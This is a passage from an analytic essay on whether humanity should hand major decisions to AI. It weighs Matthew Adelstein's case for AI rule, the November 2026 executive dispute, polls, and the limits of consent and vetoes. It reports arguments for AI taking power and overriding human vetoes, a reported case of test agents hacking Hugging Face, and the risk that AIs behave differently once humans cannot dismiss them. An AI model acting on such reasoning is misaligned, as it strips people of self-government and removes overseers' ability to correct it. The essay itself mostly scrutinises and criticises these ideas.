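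The enhanced members could also reach an answer that is right from their own point of view but does not address the question ordinary people asked. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of posthumans, whose needs could come to outweigh human needs. This reason may hold only for humans. If so, neither a posthuman who did not share it nor a human who acted on it would be making a mistake.

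Unenhanced people would also be judges in their own case, because they would be deciding whether to keep their power. When a dispute has no neutral judge, people often require both sides to agree. This is another reason to give the unenhanced a veto, although a veto would not settle who was right.

Emulation would allow one further check. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that saved earlier states of a digital mind could observe the effects of later changes to it and approve or veto them. The assembly could save a copy of each emulated member before enhancement and, twenty years later, ask the saved copies what they thought of the conclusion. If most of them were appalled, it would be hard to claim that ordinary people would have reached the same view. Their approval would show less, since the enhanced members might be able to persuade them of almost anything.

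With a compromise, it would matter less who reached the reflection's conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the universe's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them, or 99.99 percent to those minds and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the future could be so rich. They could let others live by the reflection's conclusion without accepting it themselves. But with one ten-thousandth of the resources, they would depend on the other side to keep its promise.

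## The proposal to hand the largest decisions to AI

Humans could also leave the reflection to AI systems and let them act on what they conclude. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the fullest recent case for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches how the world might cope with very advanced AI. He wants a "handoff" in which AI takes over most high-stakes decisions, and he wants the AIs in charge to study moral philosophy and revise their values as they learn.

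### Virtue, competence and speed

Adelstein expects AIs to become better rulers than humans because they could be more virtuous, more competent and faster. He argues that evolution limited human compassion and honesty, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind. He already finds AIs nicer and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to most presidents if its preferences were coherent enough for the job. More capable AIs could also solve hard practical problems, such as dividing the resources of space without a wasteful race. Their speed could matter because some dangers might develop faster than any human could respond.

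An AI's politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how it would use power. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Adelstein agrees that today's models are not ready, and he sets six conditions for handing the largest decisions to AI. People would need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims. The AIs would have to be good at philosophy and want to find out what is right. They would have to stay willing to change their values, but hold coherent preferences that changed only for good reasons. They would need enough intelligence for the decisions they were given, which in most cases means far more than humans have. They would also have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as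 those involved in running a company, and then advise humans on large ones for a time.

Power could pass to AI gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, including influence through voting. Adelstein would welcome a similar process if the AIs were morally scrupulous rather than built to maximize profit. He compares it to the way each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should. But the old give way to the young because they die, and they have usually raised their successors. Adelstein accepts that even a gradual handoff would involve some deliberate decisions, above all whether to give AIs control of the legal system. Citizens could insist on voting on these decisions.

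He thinks that humans, even with good advice, would waste most of what the future could offer, because so much depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled. For example, totalists judge a population by its total well-being, so they might prefer a vast number of barely happy lives to a smaller number of very happy ones. Critical-level theorists think an extra life is an improvement only if it is happier than some threshold. The ideal future according to either theory could be nearly worthless, or even bad, according to the other.

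Adelstein guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. If humans stay in charge, he expects a world without such guidance, which he guesses would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. On these figures, human control would lose more than 99 percent of the possible value, but nobody has a way to measure either figure.

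If moral questions have no true answers, he would have the AIs decide as a parliament would, with seats divided according to the moral views humans would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humans would become totalists, totalists would get half the seats. But living people would not elect this parliament. The AIs would have to estimate what people would think under conditions nobody has experienced, and anyone who disliked the estimate would struggle to show it was wrong.

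### Rights for digital minds

The obvious objection to handing power to AI is that it would disenfranchise humanity. Adelstein answers that human control would probably disenfranchise far more minds. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. Humans might give these minds no say and treat them terribly. One way to hand off power would be to give digital minds the vote, which would put them in control if they far outnumbered humans.

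If digital minds can suffer, that is a good argument for giving them rights but a weaker one for letting AI rule. Laws against cruelty protect animals without letting them govern. Mill would reply that rulers neglect anyone who has no vote, so digital minds may need votes as well as protection. But a claim to a vote does not depend on skill at philosophy, and a billion digital minds doing clerical work might be as selfish and as uninterested in ethics as human voters are. If a few wise AIs governed instead, they would rule over those minds as well as over humans. Concern for excluded minds therefore supports an enormous democracy, with all the difficulties of giving votes to minds that can be copied, rather than government by the AIs that meet Adelstein's six conditions.

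Adelstein says that in a world full of digital minds, people could prevent handoff only by disenfranchising them. But humans could decide not to create so many. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that developers might prefer to build a few very large minds. Adelstein replies that nearly all minds would end up digital if even a few people mass-produced them. That possibility is at least as good a reason to regulate mass production as to hand over power.

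### Dividing up space

Adelstein also proposes a compromise in which humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks most people would lose little they care about, since distant stars would take a very long time to reach.

This is his best answer, because it would leave humans something to govern. But it is unclear who could accept the offer. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim sovereignty over any part of space, so no government owns the part it would be giving away. A worldwide referendum could approve the division, but it would also bind people who voted no and descendants who might want to live elsewhere.

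Voters would also find the terms hard to judge. The sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. If humans received the one ten-thousandth share that Shulman and Bostrom considered, they would have at least ten million stars in this galaxy alone. Voters might find both this share and an offer of the sun alone generous, because they have never needed more than one star. The AIs could explain the difference, but they would be the other party to the deal, and voters would have no independent expert like the geologist a farmer can hire before selling mineral rights.

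The compromise also fits badly with concern for digital minds, because humans with full control of the solar system could mistreat the ones who lived there. Adelstein accepts the risk of serious moral mistakes nearby in exchange for good values everywhere else, but the digital minds harmed by those mistakes would not have agreed to that exchange. He also admits that most people might be horrified if the AIs filled distant space with something like the totalist's barely happy lives.

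### Whether votes matter only for their results

Adelstein also answers that voting may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, that children cannot vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop.

These cases all differ substantially from handoff, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment. Adelstein says he cannot discuss the literature in detail, and he claims only that it is plausible that participation has purely instrumental value.

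As a reply to Estlund, this begs the question. Inferring that the AIs may rule because they make better decisions repeats the expert/boss fallacy. The view that humans should govern themselves is reasonable, even if it is mistaken, and on Estlund's account that is enough to block a justification that people who hold it cannot accept. The answer also does not address Donahue's objection that a people under AI rule would have too little chance to achieve anything morally important itself.

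Adelstein's stronger argument is that the stakes outweigh the value of voting, which he grants matters for its own sake. He reasons that handing the decisions to AI would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. He says that taking away one person's vote would have been worth it if it had prevented a war that destroyed a continent. Estlund could not easily dismiss this argument, since he has himself asked how much injustice people should tolerate for the sake of equal power.

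People can recognize the destruction of a continent as a disaster without settling any dispute in moral philosophy, but the benefits of handing the largest decisions to AI depend on how many digital minds will exist, how humans would treat them, and whether creating more happy beings is a benefit at all. Reasonable people disagree about each of these. Anyone who seized power sincerely believing he would be kinder to future digital minds could make the same calculation.

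### A vote on answers that people would reject

Adelstein doubts that humans would follow good moral advice. If AIs reached conclusions people disliked, he expects many would not believe them and others would believe them but not care. He notes that people who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change how they live. If AIs proved that humans should do far more for wild animals, he thinks humans would probably ignore the proof. He also expects the most important moral corrections to be unusually unpopular, because people have already made the changes they did not mind making.

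This is a reason to take decisions away from humans, but it makes a ratifying vote very hard to design. If the AIs announced their conclusions and then asked for approval, they would, by Adelstein's own prediction, lose in the cases where he thinks their judgment matters most. If the public voted before the AIs reached any conclusions, the proposal might pass, but only because nobody would know yet what it would lead to. To make that vote honest, voters would have to be told that the AIs may do things most voters would refuse if asked.

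People can knowingly agree to bind themselves in this way. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and Forethought's podcast episode with Adelstein discusses whether humanity should do the same. Constitutions similarly prevent a future majority from persecuting a minority. But Odysseus knew what he would be tempted to do and why it was a mistake, and his crew untied him once the danger had passed. Voters would be binding themselves against objections they had not yet thought of, which might be good, and they would also be binding their neighbors who voted no.

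Adelstein would ideally make an early handoff reversible through a legal process, which he compares to a constitutional convention, by which humans could take back power. This would meet one of the strongest objections to AI succession if the AIs in control of the courts and the army obeyed the result. But humans would be most likely to use the process when the AIs reached an unwelcome conclusion, and he thinks those are the cases in which humans should not have the last word. If the process is easy to use, humans keep the veto he wants to remove, but if it is difficult, the AIs may do irreversible things before anyone can stop them.

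He dislikes a human veto because he thinks it would make decisions worse, just as Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if an amateur could veto his moves. But a chess player has to move when his turn comes, so vetoing his best move forces him to play a worse one, whereas humanity can often wait. Waiting may be the worst choice in an emergency, and there is a good case for letting AIs act quickly then for purposes that people have already approved, but deciding what to do with the galaxy is not that kind of emergency.

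### Examining a better philosopher

Adelstein's plan depends on knowing when AIs have become good enough at moral philosophy. If they claimed to have found an objective moral truth, he would rely on their judgment of whether it was one, once people had tested their ability. He suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better than the best humans, and designing benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

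We could learn a good deal from such tests, because philosophers are often better at recognizing a strong argument than at inventing one. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper whose counterexamples persuaded most of his colleagues that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Examiners could grade a mix of AI and human papers without knowing which were which, and count how often the AI produced counterexamples as good as Gettier's.

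It would be harder to test whether an AI's conclusions were right. One objection, from a critique that a newsletter reader generated with AI, is that philosophers have no agreed answers to grade against. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, roughly a third leaned toward each of the three main moral theories. Examiners could still agree on the quality of an argument whose conclusion they rejected, as good teachers do. But they could not grade an AI that reasoned in ways none of them could follow. They can use the test to certify an AI up to their own level and perhaps somewhat beyond, but Adelstein wants to hand over most decisions only to AIs that are immensely superior.

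A test could even select the wrong AIs. Adelstein requires candidates to sometimes hold moral views that people do not, and Forethought's podcast raises the danger that humans would reject AIs whose answers seemed weird and so lock in something mediocre. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate AIs have made real moral discoveries, all of which sound strange, and that the other 900 give no strange answers. If examiners pass 10 percent of the AIs with strange answers and 80 percent of the rest, 10 discoverers pass along with 720 others. The discoverers' share falls from 10 percent of the candidates to about 1.4 percent of those that pass.

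The podcast also discusses letting AIs design the tests for other AIs. Humans would examine the first system, which would examine a slightly better one, and so on. The host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that this would work well enough. If each examiner had a 5 percent chance of certifying a bad successor, a chain of ten examinations would avoid this error only about 60 percent of the time. Another idea is to train AIs to reason by different methods and compare their conclusions. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had learned from different human writings, or if their developers had rewarded different kinds of answers.

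One of Adelstein's trial tasks for an AI is to run a company. This would test whether the AI could make money without cheating its customers, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the AI could identify a future worth having.

### Who would hold the keys

An AI could also change after passing every test. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. Whoever secretly kept that power after handoff would control every institution. Adelstein replies that AIs swayed by a company or a state presumably would not be virtuous, and that if a state made them virtuous, it is unclear why their decisions would be bad. The reader answers that a company could build virtuous AIs to win the public's trust, then take control of the AIs.

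The reader is right that someone could later tamper with an AI that is virtuous now. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need soldiers and officials to obey them, and some may refuse. Someone who could reprogram the army and the civil service would not face such refusals. The reader also thinks that, given enough time, somebody is almost certain to succeed. Even if the chance of a successful takeover were only 1 percent a year, it would reach about 63 percent over a century.

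Adelstein proposes several safeguards against power grabs. Governments could forbid any AI that serves one group's narrow interests from having too much power. An international project could build the AIs that would govern, or regulators could require developers to make AIs virtuous and restrict who may build them, as they do with nuclear bombs. Governments could also refuse to hand over power unless the leading companies' AIs agreed on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion.

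Requiring several AIs to agree would make it much harder for one company to write its own interests into the plan. This requirement would not help if the companies cooperated or a hacker broke into all the systems. The reader points out that a conspiracy would need only a few people. The safeguards also depend on strong governments that can supervise AI companies before the handoff. Afterward, AIs would have to enforce the rules against tampering with AIs, and humans would have trouble telling whether they were still doing so.

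### Advice that nobody could refuse

Humans might avoid some of these dangers by keeping the final decision and using a superintelligent AI only as an adviser. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that humans would really keep it. They argue that legitimate power depends on conditional authorization, in which rough equals give someone power and can withdraw it. They think the authorization would become unconditional once a supposedly superintelligent agent shaped political decisions, because "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" They add that citizens would lose part of the basis for their self-respect, which comes from seeing themselves as people whose claims count.

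This argument goes too far if it means that nobody could have a good reason to resist. A citizen can reject a plan because she does not want what it would bring, even if the AI's forecast is accurate, and a legislature can keep the legal power to switch the adviser off. But the political pressure to follow the AI is real. A president who followed its advice and failed could say that any sensible person would have done the same, while one who ignored it and failed would have no such excuse. After a few such failures, overruling the AI might end a career even though it remained legal. Danaher's tax inspectors face a small version of this problem when they decide whether to stop a summons.

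### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to give AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Mills reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills describes the remarks as aimed at what some see as the worldview of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, though neither man named the company. She reports that in February Amodei spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge," even where AI would decide better.

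Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security," and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by Mills's first article. *Anthropic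 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

Observers disagree about whether to believe the denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writings reasonably suggest support for a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. All the executives had commercial reasons to appear to be on the public's side. Their public positions are close to one another and far from Adelstein's.

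Amodei's distinction is useful. A passenger who lets an AI drive still chooses the destination and can tell whether he has arrived. But the line is harder to draw when the task is to build the next AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei wants humans to supervise that kind of work. People could also delegate so many separate tasks that nobody understood the whole. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science. AI would then have considerable power even if nobody had asked it to govern.

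Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says some people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and told a Harvard audience that he despises it. He published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. He argued in it that believers in the consensus have overestimated how fast AI would displace people, as The Harvard Crimson reports. But he conceded that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be given up if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones.

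Mowshowitz complains that the critics of handover have no workable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants to use trusted AIs to monitor the others and keep them under human control, but he thinks humanity will lose control on its current path. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that is better than a handover, which is to avoid building superintelligent AI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a related objection to Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology, and that nobody has voted on that. Amodei said in September that he would favor some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, and that it would take years to set up. He has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could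 arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology could arrive well before the oversight does.

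## Asking the public to consent to superintelligence

The best-known demand for a public say in whether to build superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The signatories want a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in." More than 133,000 people have signed, according to Rost. They include five Nobel laureates, by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

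Much of the criticism concerns enforcement. Dean Ball argued that only a global organization with almost unchecked power could stop everyone from building superintelligence. He also asked how existing research could continue if people had to prove a system safe first. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports this exchange and explains why he signed. In his view, the Statement publicly establishes that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and detailed policies can come later. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Mindplex, faults the signatories for ignoring geopolitics and the failure of earlier campaigns.

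One of Mowshowitz's readers objects that no technology, from fire to the cellphone, ever met the Statement's two conditions. That is probably true, but people could regulate cars after seeing what cars did, and they might not be able to regulate a superintelligence.

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in" or specify whose support would count. Some supporters treat buy-in as consent. When the Future of Life Institute announced the Statement, it complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent," and a signatory writing for RUSI, a British defense think tank, recalls the condition as "widespread public consent." But consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong the person who consents, while people can buy into a plan that others have already adopted, as employees do when a company reorganizes.

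### What people tell pollsters

The institute published a poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), alongside the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI," which would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks.

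The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64 percent of respondents opposed developing such AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 percent includes 30 percent who chose "never," which leaves about a third of the public who might accept superhuman AI if someone showed them that it was safe.

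Whether more knowledgeable people were more cautious depended on how the pollsters measured knowledge. Among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent gave one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49 percent of those who did badly. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46 percent, supported unrestricted development. A country that adopted Brennan's exam for voters could therefore get a different result from one that relied on people's own ratings of their expertise.

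Later polls also found that Americans were cautious about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a poll described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), more than half of voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

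The wording of a question can explain some of these differences. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. The pollsters told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. About 67 percent were in favor and 16 percent opposed. The references to experts, a temporary pause and stronger regulations all make the proposal sound moderate, and a permanent ban would probably have received less support.

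Support for banning more powerful AI systems can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* survey asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Only 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety standards, but 63 percent chose a temporary ban over no rules.

People's views on AI in government are less settled. *The Perfect Politician* (Lechterman) cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51 percent of Europeans, 40 percent of Americans and more than 75 percent of people in China supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and some respondents may mainly have been expressing their opinion of politicians. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer 2026) reports that three-quarters of 1,604 Americans thought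 AI incapable of making ethical decisions.

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample whether AI should succeed humanity. Bryson Gillette came closest by asking whether certain dangers were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason, and 66 percent said human extinction was. Some respondents probably misread the question, since it is hard to believe that a third of Americans are untroubled by extinction.

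### What a patient has to understand

Even an overwhelming yes in such a poll would not be consent. To consent, people must understand what they are agreeing to, be free from improper pressure, and have a real alternative. They usually also need a way to change their minds.

People can understand what they are consenting to without being experts. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in favor of Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not told her about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her son was born with severe disabilities. Under the ruling, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Montgomery could have decided how to give birth without knowing obstetrics, provided she knew what might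 happen to her and her son and that she could have a cesarean.

A voter deciding on AI succession would similarly need to know who would hold power afterwards, how the new rulers would treat people who refused to cooperate, what could go wrong and how likely it was, whether anyone could reverse the decision, and what would happen if the country voted no. The enhanced panel could explain most of this in plain language because she would not need to follow its whole argument, just as Montgomery did not need to study medicine.

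The comparison with medical consent fails when it comes to risk. Doctors could have told Montgomery that the risk was 9 to 10 percent because they had records of many earlier births. Nobody has records of earlier successions, so any figure the panel gave would come from the argument that voters cannot follow. Patients also usually know what they want from an operation, such as less pain or a longer life, and rely on the surgeon only for how to achieve it, whereas the panel's argument is partly about what people ought to want.

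A patient may also decline the information and tell her doctor to do whatever seems best. A voter could do the same with the panel, knowing that she was taking a gamble. Unlike the patient, though, she would be gambling with other people's lives as well as her own.

A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most people want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI is proven more accurate. This can be sensible, because a less accurate doctor may still catch a mistake the AI missed. An unenhanced philosopher could similarly give voters a second opinion on the values of a panel of enhanced reasoners, but not on steps in the panel's argument that the philosopher could not follow.

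### Pressure, alternatives and changing one's mind

In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67 percent of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 percent expected anything to prevent it. People who expect succession whatever they do might vote yes just to get better terms, which would be closer to resignation than consent.

Bad circumstances do not always invalidate consent. A patient with cancer can validly agree to surgery even though the alternative is death. But it also matters who caused the circumstances. If AI companies race to build dangerous systems and then ask the public to accept a safer AI ruler as protection from the race, they are seeking to benefit from a danger they created.

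The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that the outcome of a referendum on succession could depend heavily on the alternatives on the ballot. Succession might easily beat an uncontrolled race between companies but lose badly to continued human rule with AI advisers. A fair referendum would have to include the option that opponents of succession want, and the government would have to be ready to carry it out.

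Withdrawing consent is harder. A patient can change her mind until the anesthetic takes effect, but some operations cannot be undone. One safeguard is a waiting period. Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes, normally pays for a sterilization only if the patient signed the consent form at least 30 days earlier. People can therefore consent to something irreversible. But a surgeon's power over the patient ends with the operation, whereas the AI successors' power would continue. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom.

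Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that people cannot authorize a decision unless they are sufficiently informed about it. He compares citizens to an employer whose assistant buys office furniture without asking. The employer has a complaint even if she would have chosen the same furniture, because the choice was hers to make. To be the author of her own life, a person must make decisions she can answer for, which she can hardly do if she knows nothing about their content or the reasons for them. Slater thinks the same holds for a people.

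Slater imagines an AI named Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that writes better laws than any politician. The citizens eventually vote to adopt all its proposals automatically. Slater thinks they would lose something important even if the laws matched their wishes perfectly, because a people governs itself only if it regularly authorizes decisions. A single vote to hand power to an AI would not meet that condition.

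Slater requires only that some humans can understand each explanation and explain it to the rest. If the panel's members are enhanced humans, they can understand the explanation, but they cannot explain the deciding steps to anyone else.

Asking voters to authorize a general instruction, such as "find out what future is best and bring it about," would be like asking them to sign a blank check. Slater allows that a general direction is sometimes enough, and this one is easy to understand. But voters who gave it would put no limit on what they could lose, whereas someone who signs a blank check normally risks only the money in her account.

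### Refusals that might not count

The people who voted no would not have consented, however well informed the majority was. Rost notes that some researchers consider it an impermissible imposition to develop superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out superintelligence forever, since about 8 million people would still refuse even if 99.9 percent of the world agreed.

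Supporters of succession could try to get around these refusals with one of Estlund's own ideas. Consent extracted by threats does not count, and Estlund argues that a refusal may not count either, if refusing was wrong. Suppose a flight attendant organizing help for the injured after a plane crash tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. Estlund thinks that even if he refuses, she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed, because he ought to have agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent and uses it to explain how democratic governments can have authority over people who never accepted it.

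Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, thinks such examples show only that the passenger has an urgent duty to help the injured. Following the attendant may be the best way to do that, but the passenger does not have to accept her authority. If a doctor on the plane gave better instructions, he should follow those instead.

Hall also objects that the passenger has reason to obey only orders that help with the task. If the attendant told him to fetch her suitcase, the crash would give him no reason to do it. A political authority, by contrast, is supposed to give people reasons to obey that do not depend entirely on what it orders.

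Hall argues that even if normative consent works, it favors epistocracy over democracy. If people ought to accept whichever system best deals with urgent moral problems, they ought to accept one that keeps plainly ignorant people from voting. Hall adds that Estlund's doubts about who the experts are would not apply, because no reasonable person could deny that some voters are ignorant.

Supporters of succession could use normative consent to argue that the people who voted no are bound as if they had voted yes. They would say that succession would prevent an enormous amount of suffering, that it is wrong to refuse an authority that would do so much good, and that a wrongful refusal does not count. But if this argument worked, it would work equally well if the whole country voted no, and there would be no reason to hold the referendum.

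Estlund could answer that his qualified acceptability requirement also applies to the claim that refusal is wrong, and that the claim would fail it. Hall's first two objections also support the refusers. The attendant's orders lose their force once everyone is safe, but the AI successors would keep their power after the emergency. If the urgent problem is disease, people may have a duty to let AI find cures, which is very different from a duty to let it rule. Hall's argument about ignorance supports the other side, because nearly every unenhanced voter might count as plainly ignorant on this question.

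A refusal can be wrong and still be binding. A man who won't give a kidney to his dying brother may be acting badly, but surgeons still have no right to take it. People probably have at least as strong a claim to refuse a permanent ruler.

The panel might answer that it knows succession is right. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, democratic procedures are attractive partly because people are uncertain about what is right. If people had decisive evidence that an act was required, that evidence could justify coercion directly. But the panel's evidence would not remove the public's uncertainty, and Estlund's example of the true religion shows why one group's certainty is not enough.

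### Powers that do not depend on following the argument

People can also protect themselves by keeping the power to challenge decisions. On Pettit's account, they control a government only if they can push it in a direction they choose. A passenger who screams influences a taxi driver, but she controls the taxi only if it goes where she directs. Pettit wants citizens to share this control equally and to have it regardless of whether those in power wish them well. It must also be effective enough that someone who loses can blame bad luck rather than a master's will. Citizens exercise much of this control as editors, by challenging what governments do.

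Good performance does not replace public consent. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes that social media platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organize, yet many people still questioned the companies' right to set the rules. He wants everyone affected by an AI system to have a "credible second look," with accessible ways to complain, impartial review and effective remedies. Where nobody can explain each decision, he suggests that operators publish stable principles about what the system will and will not do, and send people short reasons in plain language when a decision has serious consequences.

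These substitutes suit decisions that recur. If an agency promises that its software will never use a person's religion against her, an auditor can check thousands of its results against that promise. But a second look at AI succession would have to come before the transfer, while citizens could still act on it.

Rost usefully adds that a power of override should not require abilities people lack. A veto, a delay and a required majority all pass this test, because people can say no, wait or count votes without following the panel's argument. The drawback is that people will sometimes block a panel that is right.

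A veto does the most harm in that case, since it can prevent everything good that succession would bring. The harm also depends on how many parties hold a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of approving, they would all approve only about 14 percent of the time. A single chamber for the unenhanced with a veto would block fewer good decisions than 193 governments would.

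Delaying succession usually does less harm than rushing it. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligent rulers could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million preventable deaths. But AI working under human control might prevent most of the same deaths, so delaying succession would forgo only the good that AI could do as a ruler but not under human control. A delay of this length hardly matters for the distant future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by a single percentage point. Waiting could still be disastrous if it let a reckless rival build superintelligence first.

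Citizens could instead require the panel to prove its case. If a mistaken succession would be ten times as bad as a correct one would be good, approval makes sense only if the panel is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, likely to be right. In general, the probability must exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is the loss from a mistake and *G* is the gain from a correct decision. But someone has to estimate that probability, and if the panel said 99 percent, the public could not check the figure. A burden of proof therefore works only if it depends on evidence that outsiders can judge, and citizens would then reject a correct argument that lacked such evidence.

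A supermajority requirement is easier to apply, but it may do less than people expect, because it is harder to meet when voters think for themselves than when they copy the panel. Suppose succession is right, and the voters are the 10,001 from the jury theorem example who are each right 51 percent of the time. A simple majority will almost always approve it, but three-fifths of them almost never will. If 80 percent of voters simply trust the panel, however, a mistaken endorsement from the panel will easily pass the three-fifths threshold.

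Requiring several votes might work better. If a proposal had a 30 percent chance of passing in any one vote, it would pass three independent votes less than 3 percent of the time. With ten years between votes, the effects of persuasion would have time to fade, as they mostly did within months in experiments. But if the panel was right, the country would adopt the proposal at least twenty years late.

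A reversible trial would give the public evidence as well as time. A willing region could let AI systems run its courts for ten years while human judges kept hearing some cases, so that they could take over again. Residents could see whether the courts became faster and fairer, and they could leave. This would be expensive, and if the panel's predictions were correct, everyone outside the region would have to wait for the benefits.

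The trial could not test succession itself, because AI systems that knew humans could still dismiss them might behave differently once humans no longer could. But it could expose incompetence or broken promises, which would be good reasons to go no further.

### People who cannot be asked

People who have not been born have none of these powers, yet succession would determine how all of them live. At about 130 million births a year, more people would be born in a little over sixty years than are alive today.

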